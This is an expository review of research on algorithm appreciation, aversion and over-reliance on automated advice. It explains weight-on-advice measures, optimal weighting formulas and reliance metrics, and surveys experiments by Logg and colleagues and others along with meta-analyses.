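# Algorithm appreciation and over-reliance on automated advice

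## What counts as over-reliance and how it is measured

Algorithm appreciation is the tendency to give the same advice more weight when it seems to come from an algorithm than from a person. "Algorithm" here means any procedure that produces an answer by following rules, from a simple average to a neural network. Psychologists who study judgment named the effect. It matters wherever software advises people who make the final decision, such as on loan applications or in hospital wards.

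Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to guess someone's weight from a photograph and then showed all of them the same advice, 163 pounds. On average, people who thought the advice came from other participants moved their guesses 30 percent of the way towards it, compared with 45 percent for those who thought it came from an algorithm.

That gap shows a preference for the algorithm's advice, but it doesn't show that anybody relied on the algorithm too much. The person in the photograph weighed 164 pounds, so the advice was almost perfect, and even the people who moved 45 percent of the way toward it would have done better to go further. If the advice had been poor, moving 45 percent of the way could have been far too much. Over-reliance means giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants, and under-reliance means giving it less. A claim of over-reliance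 therefore needs separate evidence from a claim that people give an algorithm's advice more weight than a person's.

### Where the ideas come from

The oldest idea in this field is that experts resist algorithms. In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl published a book comparing the predictions of statistical formulas with those of human experts, and the formulas did better. Experts were sceptical when researchers showed them such findings. Logg and colleagues think that Meehl's account may be the first scholarly mention of distrust in algorithms, and they note that the story circulated for decades before anyone tested it. *Algorithm aversion* means giving algorithmic advice less weight than human judgment that is equally good or worse. The term caught on only after 2015, with experiments in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes.

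*Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) draws on a 1997 typology by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, who called over-reliance on machines "misuse" and under-reliance "disuse". Research on aircraft cockpits in the same decade added the term *automation bias* for letting an automated cue replace one's own checking of the evidence. It can lead to an error of commission, which means acting on wrong automated advice despite evidence against it, as when a crew shuts down a healthy engine because a warning light came on, although the other instruments read normal. If the crew misses a real fault because no alarm sounded, that is an error of omission. Experiments on AI advice mostly detect errors of commission, since they usually show people a recommendation and record who follows it.

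Automation bias overlaps with over-reliance, but it describes how a person reached a decision, whereas over-reliance means giving advice more weight than it deserves. Someone who accepts the output of excellent software without checking it shows automation bias, but their decisions may be no worse as a result.

The tools for measuring over-reliance come from psychological research that originally studied how people take advice from each other. It found that people discount the advice they get. On average they move 30–35 percent of the way towards another person's estimate, although moving halfway would generally make them more accurate. Logg and colleagues argue that someone who ignores an algorithm may distrust algorithms or may simply think too highly of their own guess, and that a comparison with human advice separates the two explanations.

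Reliance, in all this work, is a behavior, and trust, which is a feeling, is a poor proxy for it. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a customer who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that following the advice is the best option available. That customer would report low trust on a questionnaire but show full reliance in an experiment.

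### The judge-advisor design

Experiments on numerical estimates mostly follow one routine, which psychologists call the judge-advisor system. The participant plays the judge. She sees a problem and commits herself to a first estimate. The experimenter then shows her the advice and tells her where it came from. She gives a final estimate, which may be the same as her first, and often stands to win a bonus for accuracy, so that she has a reason to use the advice well. The result is her *weight on advice*:

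weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

A weight of 0 means that the person ignored the advice, and 1 means that they adopted it outright. Someone who first guesses 183 pounds, sees advice of 163 and settles on 177 has moved 6 pounds of a possible 20, which gives a weight of 0.30. Settling on 174 would give 0.45.

Experimenters use the routine in two main ways. In a label experiment, all participants get the same advice and only its stated source differs, so any difference in how much weight they give it must come from what they believe about the source. In an experiment with planted errors, the experimenter shows participants wrong advice to see whether they follow it. Label experiments measure appreciation, but on their own they cannot detect over-reliance because they don't establish how much weight the advice deserved.

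The formula is undefined when the first guess equals the advice, and it can produce extreme values when the two are close. For example, a judge who starts at 164, sees advice of 163 and ends at 160 gets a weight of 4. Logg and colleagues follow the usual practice of resetting weights above 1 to 1 and weights below 0 to 0.

### How much weight the advice deserves

Whether 0.45 is too much depends on how good the judge and the adviser are. Let s be the standard deviation of the judge's own errors, roughly their typical size, and a the standard deviation of the adviser's. Assume for now that neither tends to guess too high or too low, and that their errors are independent, so that knowing one says nothing about the other. If the judge puts weight w on the advice, her final error is (1 − w) times her own error plus w times the adviser's. Her expected squared error is then

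(1 − w)²s² + w²a²

and this is smallest when

w = s² / (s² + a²).

When the judge and adviser are equally accurate, the best weight to give the advice is one half. The more accurate the adviser is relative to the judge, the closer the best weight is to 1.

The table applies the weights from the photograph experiment, 0.30 under the human label and 0.45 under the algorithm label, to two hypothetical judges. One has s = 20 and an adviser with a = 10, and the other has s = 10 and an adviser with a = 20. The first two rows give their expected squared errors, and the other two repeat the calculation for correlated errors.

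| Judge's error (s) | Adviser's error (a) | Correlation of errors | Best weight | Squared error with no advice | At weight 0.30 | At weight 0.45 | At best weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 0.80 | 400 | 205 | 141 | 80 |
| 10 | 20 | 0 | 0.20 | 100 | 85 | 111 | 80 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 400 | 247 | 191 | 100 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.00 | 100 | 127 | 161 | 100 |

Appreciation helps the weak judge with the good adviser. Raising her weight on the advice from 0.30 to 0.45 cuts her error from 205 to 141, and she is still under-relying, since the best weight is 0.80. For the good judge with the weak adviser, the same increase raises the error from 85 to 111, which is worse than the 100 she would have had without advice.

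The good judge also shows that over-reliance begins before advice does harm. At 0.30, she gives the advice more than the best weight of 0.20, yet her error is still lower than it was before the advice. The error curve is symmetric around the best weight, so the break-even point is always twice that weight, here 0.40. Between 0.20 and 0.40 she over-relies but still gains, and above 0.40 she would be better off with no adviser.

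Independence is the shakiest of the assumptions. Judge and adviser look at the same photograph, and a misleading camera angle may fool both. An algorithm that learned from human answers may also have picked up human mistakes. With correlation ρ between the errors, the best weight becomes

w = (s² − ρsa) / (s² + a² − 2ρsa),

a result that the lecture notes *COMBINATION OF FORECASTS* derive in full. If the two sources are equally accurate, the best weight stays at one half whatever the correlation. If they are not, correlation shifts weight towards the more accurate one. At a correlation of 0.5 the weak judge in the table should drop her own guess entirely, and the good judge should ignore her adviser. Even the modest weight of 0.30 now makes the good judge worse off, at 127 against 100.

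At still higher correlations, the best weight on the poorer source becomes negative. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026) point out in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* that this happens once the correlation exceeds the ratio of the smaller error to the larger. If an adviser makes the same mistake as the judge, only bigger, the advice reveals the direction of the mistake, and the judge should move away from the advice. No sensible person does this with a stranger's guess, and there is a good statistical reason not to. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of half a century of work on merging predictions, traces the best-weight formula to a 1969 paper by John Bates and Clive Granger, who suggested ignoring the correlations in practice because estimates of them are so poor. Later tests on many more series supported this advice. Ignoring the correlation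 leads back to s² / (s² + a²), and a judge who has no idea which source is better can do little more than weight them equally, which is why one half is the standard for advice from a single peer.

An average weight can also hide what individuals are doing. Soll and Larrick (2009), in *Strategies for Revising Judgment*, found that people tend either to choose one of the two estimates or to average them. A mean weight of 0.30 might therefore come from a crowd in which everybody moves 30 percent of the way to the advice, or from one in which 30 percent of people adopt the advice and the rest ignore it. For the good judge with the weak, independent adviser, the expected squared error is 85 in the first case and averages 190 in the second. Compared with no advice, the first crowd's error is lower and the second's is nearly double.

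Logg and colleagues applied a standard of this kind to one set of participants. They told some that the advice came from one randomly chosen person, and others that an algorithm had based it on the estimates of 314 people. The formula gives a weight of 0.5 for a single peer's estimate and 314/315, or nearly 1, for the average of 314 peers' estimates. Participants gave the person's advice a weight of 0.24 and the algorithm's 0.34. They favored the algorithm but under-relied on both, and by a much wider margin on the algorithm.

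A person can also be averse to an algorithm and still over-rely on it. For example, someone might give a person's advice a weight of 0.45 and an algorithm's 0.30 when both deserve 0.20. Preferring the algorithm is not necessarily a mistake. If algorithms are more accurate than laypeople at the task, then knowing that the advice came from an algorithm is useful information, and a careful judge would use it.

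### Decisions with a right and a wrong answer

Much of the software in medicine is decision support, which gives a professional a reading, a risk estimate or a recommendation but leaves the decision to them. When the decision is yes or no, such as whether to operate, a doctor cannot move part of the way towards the software's opinion. Researchers therefore usually count accepting wrong advice as over-reliance and rejecting right advice as under-reliance. *In Search of Verifiability* (2023) gives the common definition of appropriate reliance as agreeing with the AI when it is right and disagreeing when it is wrong, but says the literature has not defined the term well.

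*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) describes the two simplest measures of reliance. The agreement fraction is the share of all decisions that match the system's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the system's answer. Neither accounts for who was right, so neither can distinguish over-reliance from justified agreement.

Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of rates that do. The person answers first, sees the advice and answers again. Cases where the first answer already matched the advice drop out, because they cannot show whether the advice had any influence. What remains is this:

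- *Relative AI reliance*: of the cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice right, the share in which the person switches to the advice.
- *Relative self-reliance*: of the cases where the first answer was right and the advice wrong, the share in which the person keeps the first answer.

A shortfall from 1 in relative AI reliance is under-reliance. A shortfall in relative self-reliance is over-reliance.

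An invented example shows how much the simpler measures leave out. Four readers each judge 100 yes-or-no cases. Working alone, each reader is right on 80 cases. The software is also right on 80, and each reader's errors are independent of the software's. Each reader therefore initially agrees with the software on 68 cases, 64 where both are right and 4 where both are wrong. They disagree on the other 32, and each is right on 16 of those.

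| Reader | Agreement | Switch fraction | Relative AI reliance | Relative self-reliance | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores all advice | 68% | 0% | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| Switches only when the software is right | 84% | 50% | 1 | 1 | 96% |
| Switches only when the software is wrong | 84% | 50% | 0 | 0 | 64% |
| Always follows the software | 100% | 100% | 1 | 0 | 80% |

The reader who uses the software perfectly and the one who uses it as badly as possible agree with it equally often and have the same switch fraction. The reader who never looks at the advice still agrees with it 68 percent of the time. By the common definition, that reader also over-relies, because their final answer matches the software's in 4 of the 20 cases the software gets wrong.

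Published studies measure reliance differently. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that use the final decision alone, ten that use the two rates, and two that use whether the AI's influence helped or hurt. When the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer and the person sticks with it, the final-decision approach counts this as over-reliance, while the two-rate approach doesn't count it at all. Over-reliance percentages from different studies are therefore not directly comparable.

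The two rates also need to be read together. Someone who switches at random in 30 percent of disagreements will score 0.30 on relative AI reliance and 0.70 on relative self-reliance, so only a sum above 1 suggests any ability to tell good advice from bad. Schemmer and colleagues tried their measure on a task in which participants sorted hotel reviews into genuine and fake, with advice from a program that they had arranged to be wrong on half of the reviews shown. Participants who saw the advice alone scored 0.296 on relative AI reliance and 0.719 on relative self-reliance. They switched to the AI's answer in about 30 percent of the cases where it was right and they were wrong, and in about 28 percent of the cases where it was wrong and they were right, so they seem to have switched seldom and with almost no sense of when they should. Schemmer and colleagues take the 0.719 as a sign that people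 could spot wrong advice and stand by their own answer, which seems too generous.

Both rates require people to give a first answer before they see the advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023) note in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* that in many real settings nobody makes an independent decision before the software's output appears, and that people who have already committed to an answer may anchor on it. An experiment that asks for a first answer could therefore find less over-reliance than the same software would cause in daily use. Showing the case and advice together is closer to practice, but researchers then can't tell what the person would have decided alone. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 20 asked for a first answer, and 20 recruited novices.

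A study that does not record participants' answers before they see the advice should at least report results for right and wrong advice separately. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) does this, and reports that participants overrode wrong AI advice 40.0 percent of the time when it came without explanations. Overall accuracy is not a substitute for these separate results. Schoeffer and colleagues show that accuracy can rise simply because people follow more of the AI's recommendations, without getting better at catching its errors.

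A deeper objection to counting accepted errors is that it means judging people by how things turned out. Suppose the software is right 90 percent of the time and the person 60 percent, and nothing in the case helps her tell good advice from bad. Her best policy is to follow the software every time, which raises her accuracy from 60 to 90 percent but gives her a relative self-reliance of 0, the worst possible score.

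Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) address this problem in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*. They measure reliance as the share of disagreements between a person and an AI in which the person goes with the AI. A person over-relies if that share is higher than it would be for a rational decision-maker with the same information, and under-relies if it is lower. By this definition, the woman who always follows the 90-percent software is not over-relying.

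Guo and colleagues divide the loss from bad decisions into two parts. One comes from following the AI too often or too seldom overall. The other, which they call discrimination loss, comes from following it in the wrong cases. In the table of four readers, the best and the worst user of the software both follow it in half of their disagreements with it, so the whole gap between 96 and 64 percent accuracy is discrimination loss. People who cannot tell which advice is good will both reject good advice and accept bad advice, which explains a puzzle in earlier experiments. Participants working with an AI often did worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they followed it too little, yet most of their losses came from accepting its mistakes, which looks like following it too much.

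In any experiment with planted errors, the software may have been accurate until the experimenter made it fail. If so, people who follow its wrong advice are harmed by relying on it. Whether they also gave it more weight than its record justified depends on what they knew of that record and what evidence they had in front of them.

All of these measures assume that advice is a single answer, either right or wrong, but chatbots seldom give advice in that form. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that a chatbot's reply may be partly correct, that users take only some of it, and that the chatbot's influence builds up over many turns. Neither an agreement score nor a weight on advice can show that a user accepted an argument but rejected the recommendation it was meant to support.

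## Experiments in which only the label on the advice changes

The photograph experiment was the first in a series by Logg and colleagues, who started with a task that has a checkable answer, then moved towards tasks where one might expect people to want a human opinion. In the first three experiments, the advice was the average of earlier participants' estimates. Averaging is a simple algorithm, so the experimenters could truthfully attribute the same number to either an algorithm or other people.

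In the second experiment, 215 people forecast where ten songs would stand that week on the Billboard Hot 100, an American popularity chart, after seeing a graph of each song's earlier ranks. In the third, 286 people read a description of someone called Julia or Mike, looked at a photograph of a possible date, and predicted how attractive and funny Julia or Mike would find that person and how much they would enjoy a dinner together. The table gives the average weight on advice under each label, and includes two later experiments from the same paper.

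| Task | People | Human source, as described | Weight under human label | Weight under algorithm label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight | 202 | Average of past participants | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Song ranks | 215 | 275 other participants | 0.21 | 0.37 |
| Romantic attraction | 286 | 48 people | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| A person's weight, repeated | 102 | One other participant | 0.35 | 0.50 |
| Visual estimate, follow-up | 671 | One random participant out of 314 | 0.24 | 0.34 |

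The algorithm label also raised people's confidence in their guesses more than the human label did. In the photograph task, participants initially estimated a chance of about 71 percent that their guess was within 10 pounds of the truth. After the advice, that figure rose to 80 percent under the algorithm label and 75 percent under the human one. People who were better with numbers gave more weight than others to the algorithm's advice, but not to the human advice. Age made no difference to how much weight people gave the advice.

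Specialists expected the reverse. Logg and colleagues showed the matchmaking materials to 119 researchers, many of them reached through the mailing list of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making, and offered a chance to win $100 for accurate predictions. On average, the researchers predicted that participants would give human advice 0.14 more weight than the algorithm's, but participants gave it 0.12 less. The senior researchers predicted no more accurately than the graduate students.

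### Choosing an adviser, and choosing against oneself

Participants in these experiments each saw only one adviser. To test whether comparing advisers side by side would change the result, Logg and colleagues let 52 people choose between advice from an algorithm and advice from another participant, and 39 of them (75 percent) chose the algorithm.

People choose an algorithm less often when the alternative is their own judgment than when it is another person's. In another experiment, 403 people estimated a US state's rank by number of departing airline passengers, with a bonus of up to a dollar for accuracy. Before estimating, they chose whose answer would determine their bonus. When the alternative was another participant's estimate, 88 percent chose the algorithm, compared with 66 percent when it was their own. Participants were more confident in their own estimates than in another participant's,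 but most confident in the algorithm's. These results fit Logg and colleagues' point that overconfidence can be mistaken for aversion to algorithms, since earlier studies had often compared the algorithm with the participant's own judgment.

The experimenters described the algorithm as a "sophisticated model, put together by thoughtful analysts", and said nothing as flattering about the human alternatives. This praise may have made both percentages higher than the word "algorithm" alone would have. The drop from 88 to 66 percent is more reliable evidence because both groups read the same description.

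### National security professionals

Experts behaved differently in an experiment by Logg and colleagues, which compared 70 people who worked in national security, mostly for the US government, with 301 online participants. Everyone estimated the weight of the person in the photograph and the probabilities of three events: that Tesla would deliver more than 80,000 electric cars in 2016, that a North American or EU government would impose sanctions over a cyber attack or cyber espionage before the end of that year, and that Britain would formally start leaving the EU before July 2017. The advice on the three events came from a public forecasting tournament, and the experimenters credited it either to an algorithm or to the tournament's forecasters.

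The online participants again gave more weight to the advice when it was labeled as coming from an algorithm. The professionals gave little weight to the advice under either label, less than the 30 percent that people usually give. The two groups' forecasts were about equally accurate when the advice was labeled as human, but the professionals' forecasts were less accurate than the online participants' when it was labeled as an algorithm's. Logg and colleagues conclude that the professionals' reluctance to take advice made their forecasts less accurate.

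The evidence that the professionals were reluctant to use the advice is stronger than the evidence that this reluctance made their forecasts worse. The experimenters used Brier scores, which run from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for the worst possible. An answer of 50 percent always scores 0.50. The advice scored 0.08 on Tesla, 0.42 on Britain and 1.55 on the sanctions, which the tournament had put at 12 percent and which came on December 29. Its average was 0.68, so a participant who adopted all three figures would have done worse than one who answered 50 percent every time. Had the sanctions come a few days later, after the year ended, the same 12 percent would have scored 0.03. Three events are too few to establish that ignoring this advice was a mistake, especially when a few days' difference in one of them would have changed the score so much. The groups also differed in more than expertise.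 The professionals were older on average, and 67 of the 70 were men, compared with about half of the online participants.

### More weight than a person gets, less than the advice deserves

In the follow-up with 671 people, the experimenters told participants whether the advice came from one random peer or from an algorithm that drew on all 314 people in the pool. The peer's advice should have received a weight of 0.5 and the algorithm's a weight of nearly 1. Participants underweighted the peer's advice by 0.26 and the algorithm's by 0.66.

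Participants showed both algorithm appreciation and under-reliance. They gave the algorithm 0.10 more weight than the person, but should have given it about 0.50 more.

One might object that the standard of nearly 1 assumes that the errors of 314 people cancel out, which they won't if the same picture misleads everyone. As it happens, this makes no difference. Suppose that everyone's errors have variance s² and that the errors of any two people have correlation r, with r below 1. The error in the average of n people then has variance s²(r + (1 − r)/n), and its covariance with the judge's own error is rs². Putting both into the formula for correlated errors gives

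w = (s² − rs²) / (s² + s²(r + (1 − r)/n) − 2rs²) = n / (n + 1),

and r drops out. A mistake that everyone makes is already in the judge's own estimate, so she can't escape it by ignoring the crowd. What she can get rid of is the part of her error that is peculiar to her, and in the average of 314 people hardly any error of that sort remains. A weight of 0.34 would be right only for a judge whose own peculiar error was about a twenty-fifth the size of a typical participant's.

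The follow-up is the weakest test of the label in the series, though, because its two descriptions differed in both the kind of source and the number of people behind the advice. The word "algorithm", the number 314, or both might explain the extra 0.10.

### What people read into the word "algorithm"

The other experiments have a milder form of the same problem, because the label can change how good people think identical advice is. Someone who reads that the advice comes from "an algorithm" may picture a program that has learned from thousands of photographs, and would then have good reason to give the advice extra weight.

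The wording of the labels varied across the series. In the first photograph task, the two labels described nearly the same thing. One group read that an algorithm "ran calculations based on estimates of participants from a past study", and the other read that the number was the average estimate of participants from a past experiment. In the song task, the algorithm had no description at all, while the human label mentioned 275 people. By the formula above, an average of 275 people deserves almost full weight, so a reader who understood averages had more reason to trust the advice labeled as human, but participants gave it less weight.

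Most participants probably did not reason this way. The gap between the labels was 0.15 both in the first photograph task, where the human source was an average, and in the repeat, where it was one other participant. The two samples differed, so the comparison is loose, but it fits Logg and colleagues' impression that people paid little attention to the quality of the advice. When the researchers asked 226 people what an algorithm is, 42 percent described mathematics, an equation or a calculation, and 26 percent described a step-by-step procedure. Most people therefore seem to have known roughly what an algorithm is, whatever they believed about its accuracy.

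*Putting a human in the loop* took a more direct approach, telling participants that recommendations from a human and from an algorithm were equally accurate on average. They still chose the algorithm 66 percent of the time, and giving them the option of adjusting the recommendation raised the figure by another 7 percentage points. If they believed what they were told, they preferred the algorithm for some reason other than expected accuracy.

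*Drivers and influence of social conformity on decision making in human-AI teams* reports a result in the opposite direction. Its experiments distinguished between following advice because it carries information and following it because people like to go along with others. Human and AI advisers had the same influence as sources of information, but when the experimenters presented them as equally reliable, people were more inclined to go along with the humans. This difference disappeared in a second study, in which the advisers' accuracy varied. Telling people that two sources are equally good therefore doesn't reliably produce a preference for either one. It may matter that the first experiment asked people to pick an adviser, while the second measured how much advisers influenced them.

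Another limitation is that the advice in the photograph task was nearly perfect, so over-reliance would not have shown up even if people were prone to it. The matchmaking task has no true answer, because Julia and Mike exist only as descriptions.

The human advisers in most of these experiments were also ordinary participants. Logg and colleagues acknowledge that people may prefer human experts to their peers, and that this preference may be stronger than any appreciation of algorithms. *How People Evaluate AI-, Expert-, and Peer-Style Financial Advice* (2026) provides some support for this. Its participants rated the same AI-written advice about half a standard deviation higher in overall quality when it was labelled as an expert's than when it had no label. These ratings don't show how many people would have acted on the advice.

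Noah Castelo and colleagues proposed another explanation, that Logg and colleagues found appreciation because their participants were judging on behalf of other people, whereas participants in studies of aversion decided for themselves. This fits the matchmaking task but fits the others poorly, since participants guessing a weight or a song's rank were trying to win a prize for themselves.

### Harder tasks and worse advice

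Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, addressed two of these limitations. In their three preregistered experiments, about 1,500 participants in total estimated the number of people in photographs of crowds. The researchers attributed the advice either to "an algorithm trained on 5000 images" or to "the average guess of 5000 other people". They varied the difficulty by cropping a crowded picture to a quarter and enlarging that part, which left fewer people to count.

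In the first experiment, the algorithm label increased the weight participants gave to advice by 0.11 for easy pictures and by a further 0.04 for hard ones. In the second, each participant saw advice under both labels. The label's effect on easy pictures fell to 0.03, too small to distinguish from chance, and the extra weight on the algorithm's advice came almost entirely from hard pictures. The additional effect for hard pictures was nearly the same in all three experiments, but it was small. In the first experiment, difficulty increased the weight on advice from either source by 0.08 to 0.15, depending on the statistical model, which is at least twice the 0.04 it added to the label's effect.

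Earlier findings on difficulty conflict with this. Logg and colleagues found no relation between how hard people considered the photograph task and how much weight they gave the advice, and Bogert and colleagues cite another study in which people relied less on algorithms as tasks grew harder. But Bogert and colleagues changed the difficulty themselves, which is a stronger method than asking people how hard a task seemed. The extra weight participants gave the algorithm may also be reasonable, since five thousand people guessing the size of a packed crowd could all err in the same direction, and a participant might well hope that a trained program would not.

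In the third experiment, half of the advice was correct and the other half was deliberately wrong, at double the true number. Participants could partly tell good advice from bad. They gave the wrong advice less weight, by 0.11 for the crowd and by a little more than 0.14 for the algorithm. The larger drop for the algorithm resembles the better-known response to seeing an algorithm err. Yet on easy pictures, participants still gave the algorithm's wrong advice about 0.06 more weight than the crowd's.

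This pattern could turn appreciation into over-reliance, because people gave extra weight to advice labelled as algorithmic even when it was off by 100 percent. Whether that made them less accurate depends on their first guess. Someone who guesses half the true number and then moves a third of the way towards advice of twice the true number reaches the correct answer. But someone whose first guess was right becomes less accurate the further they move towards the advice.

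### Showing the adviser's record

In most label experiments, participants don't learn how well the adviser has performed before, although people who use software at work usually have some idea. In *Algorithmic versus Human Advice*, You, Yang and Li (2022) labelled identical advice as coming from an algorithm or a person, and varied whether and how participants saw the adviser's past performance. The label's effect depended on that presentation. According to the literature review *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, participants largely showed algorithm appreciation.

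In *Algorithm Appreciation Rather than Aversion in Judge-Advisor-Systems*, Darrah, Cheung and colleagues planned to test whether people would accept a mixture of human and algorithmic advice more readily than an algorithm's advice alone. They first tried to provoke aversion by giving participants feedback showing that the algorithm was good but imperfect, and failed. In two preregistered studies, participants instead discounted identical advice less when they believed it came at least partly from an algorithm. Participants gave the mixture no more weight than the algorithm alone.

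In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla varied the source of advice, the kind of business decision and whether participants saw a high but imperfect accuracy rate. Seeing the rate increased reliance on human advisers more than on algorithmic ones, particularly in reporting decisions, where the researchers expected people to feel more pressure to justify their judgment to an evaluator. This may be because people judge the remaining errors more harshly when an algorithm makes them.

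### When the label makes no difference

Several experiments have not found algorithm appreciation, and some of them help explain why the field's results look so contradictory. Himmelstein and Budescu (2023), in *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice*, asked people which kind of adviser they preferred for forecasts of world events. People preferred humans for politics and algorithms for economics, and in a second study they preferred a combination of both for each topic. These preferences did not affect how far the advice moved their forecasts, which depended mainly on how far the advice was from their first estimate and how confident the adviser was relative to them.

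In *The impact of hybrid human–algorithm advice and cost on advice solicitation* (2025), forecasters had to request advice from an adviser of their choice instead of receiving it automatically. They tended to choose the human–algorithm combination, but they revised their forecasts by similar amounts whichever source they picked, and offering the combination did not make them more accurate. When they were charged for advice, they requested it more selectively and gained more accuracy from the advice they did request.

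*Trusting the AI rather than the expert* (Wunderlich, Reis and colleagues, 2026) compared advice credited to an AI with advice credited to a human expert rather than a peer. In the study, 273 people, many of them active in the sports concerned, estimated a team's chance of winning in 70 football, handball and field hockey matches at the 2024 Olympics. Before answering, they sometimes saw a probability credited to one of the two sources. The researchers had made up these figures, setting them somewhat above or below a realistic value. Participants gave no estimate before seeing the advice, so the researchers measured its influence by comparing the answers of people who had seen a high figure with those of people who had seen a low one.

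The high and low figures were about 15 percentage points apart, and the answers that followed them differed by 4.75 points. People therefore moved their answers about a third of the way toward the figures, much as they do with other people's advice. The figures with the AI label had slightly more influence, but the difference was not statistically significant. Wunderlich and colleagues report no evidence of aversion.

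Their apparently null result still favours the AI, whose influence works out at about 5.4 points against 4.1 for the expert, or weights of roughly 0.36 and 0.27. That gap of 0.09 is close to the smallest in the table above, and given the statistical uncertainty the true gap could be anywhere from about −0.03 to 0.21. The experiment makes a strong preference for the expert unlikely, but it is compatible with appreciation as large as Logg and colleagues found. However, some participants may not have believed the labels, and participants had no stake in their answers.

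When Wunderlich and colleagues asked which source had been most helpful, 29.0 percent of participants said the expert, 17.3 percent said the AI, and about half said neither. Yet participants had been slightly more confident in their answers after seeing the AI's figure, as in the photograph experiment, and even those who called both sources useless had moved their answers towards the figures they saw. Those who named the AI had followed it considerably more than the expert, while those who named the expert had followed both about equally. Because the question came at the end, those who named the AI may simply have been describing what they had just done.

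People can also rate AI advice more highly than human advice without being more influenced by it. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people who talked to an AI adviser rated its information as more reliable, and the adviser as less annoying, than others rated a human adviser. Neither adviser changed what people did when money was at stake, and confidence in the decision did not differ significantly between people with and without advice. The advisers composed their own replies, so the study varied more than the label.

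Differences in method may also explain some of the conflicting results. Harvey and De Baets (2025), in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, compare two groups of forecasting studies. In the first, people forecast from cues, such as the income and airports of a US state, and preferred algorithms until they got feedback on outcomes, after which they preferred human judgment. In the second, people extended a series of past values, and the pattern was reversed. The first group of studies asked people to make a choice, while the second measured how they used advice, so either the task or the method could explain the difference. The song experiment doesn't fit either pattern neatly, because its participants extended a series of past ranks without feedback and still gave the algorithm more weight.

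*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reanalyzes data from a 2022 paper by Vodrahalli and colleagues, who gave people identical advice on everyday tasks under a human or an AI label. It finds that people revised their beliefs in similar ways under both labels, which is further evidence that the label has no effect. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) argues from a string of such results that people's use of advice does not depend on whether the adviser is human or artificial. That conclusion is too sweeping, given the preregistered experiments with crowds and songs. A fairer one is that the effect is modest and some designs miss it.

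The clearest evidence of algorithm appreciation comes from tasks with numerical answers in which the human advisers are anonymous peers. People also give the algorithm more weight when the picture is hard to judge, and less when the alternative is their own judgment. Subject matter does not reliably predict whether the effect appears. Online participants favored the algorithm when Logg and colleagues asked them about sanctions and Brexit, but Himmelstein and Budescu found no such effect with similar questions.

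Averaging may explain part of that last disagreement. Himmelstein (2022) reanalyzed both sets of data with a model in which people first decide, with little effort, whether to take the advice, and then work out how far to move toward it. In Logg and colleagues' data, the algorithm label affected only the first step. For example, if people who accept advice always move 60 percent of the way toward it, an average weight of 0.30 means that half of the participants accepted it, and 0.45 means that three quarters did. The professionals, who had seemed to dismiss both sources alike, were also more willing to accept the algorithm's advice. In the data on world events, Himmelstein found algorithm appreciation for forecasts with a long time horizon, which the earlier analysis had missed.

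## What pooled studies say about when people favour AI

Most label experiments test only one or two tasks, so when their results conflict, it is hard to tell whether the tasks matter or the difference is chance. A meta-analysis pools many studies, and to do so it has to put their results on one scale. That is awkward when one experiment records trust on a scale from 1 to 7, another a weight on advice, and another the number of people who signed up for a service. The usual solution is a measure called Cohen's d:

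d = (average response to AI − average response to a human) / standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much individual responses vary within the groups. A d is positive when people favored the AI and negative when they favored the human. If weights on advice had a standard deviation of 0.35, the gap of 0.15 in the photograph experiment would give a d of 0.43. A gap of 0.6 points on a trust scale with a standard deviation of 1.4 would give the same d.

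Yes-or-no outcomes need to be converted to an effect size, d. *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education* describes an experiment in which Longoni and colleagues offered people a free stress diagnosis. When a human was to make the diagnosis, 40 percent enrolled, compared with 26 percent when a computer was, although both groups read the same accuracy figures. The odds of enrolling were therefore 0.67 for the human and 0.35 for the computer. Multiplying the natural logarithm of 0.35/0.67 by √3/π gives a d of about −0.35.

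After the conversion, the number doesn't show whether people did something or only gave an opinion, and the two can conflict even within one group of people. *Investigating Patient Trust and Intention to Act in AI-Supported Clinical Decisions* asked patients about a doctor working alone, a doctor using a rule-based risk score and a doctor using AI. They trusted the doctor alone most, but they preferred decisions informed by the risk score. A risk score is also an algorithm, so an analyst would find aversion to it in the trust answers and appreciation in the preferences, and the average of the two might be close to zero.

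Pooling only behavioral measures avoids this problem. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* combined 346 effects from judge-advisor experiments and kept the original scale. People moved 32 percent of the way towards the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality. This 16-percentage-point difference equals the largest gap between the human and algorithm labels in the experiments by Logg and colleagues. The word "algorithm" may therefore influence people much like any other hint that the advice is good.

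### Capability and personal treatment

Qin and colleagues (2025), in *AI aversion or appreciation*, pooled 442 effects from 163 studies with 82,078 participants. They argue that people favor AI when it seems more capable than humans and the matter does not seem to need personal treatment. When both conditions held, the average d was 0.27 (95 percent confidence interval 0.17 to 0.37). Otherwise it was −0.50 (−0.63 to −0.37). If responses follow a bell curve, a d of 0.27 means that a random person responding to the AI is more favorable than one responding to the human 58 percent of the time. At −0.50 the figure is 36 percent.

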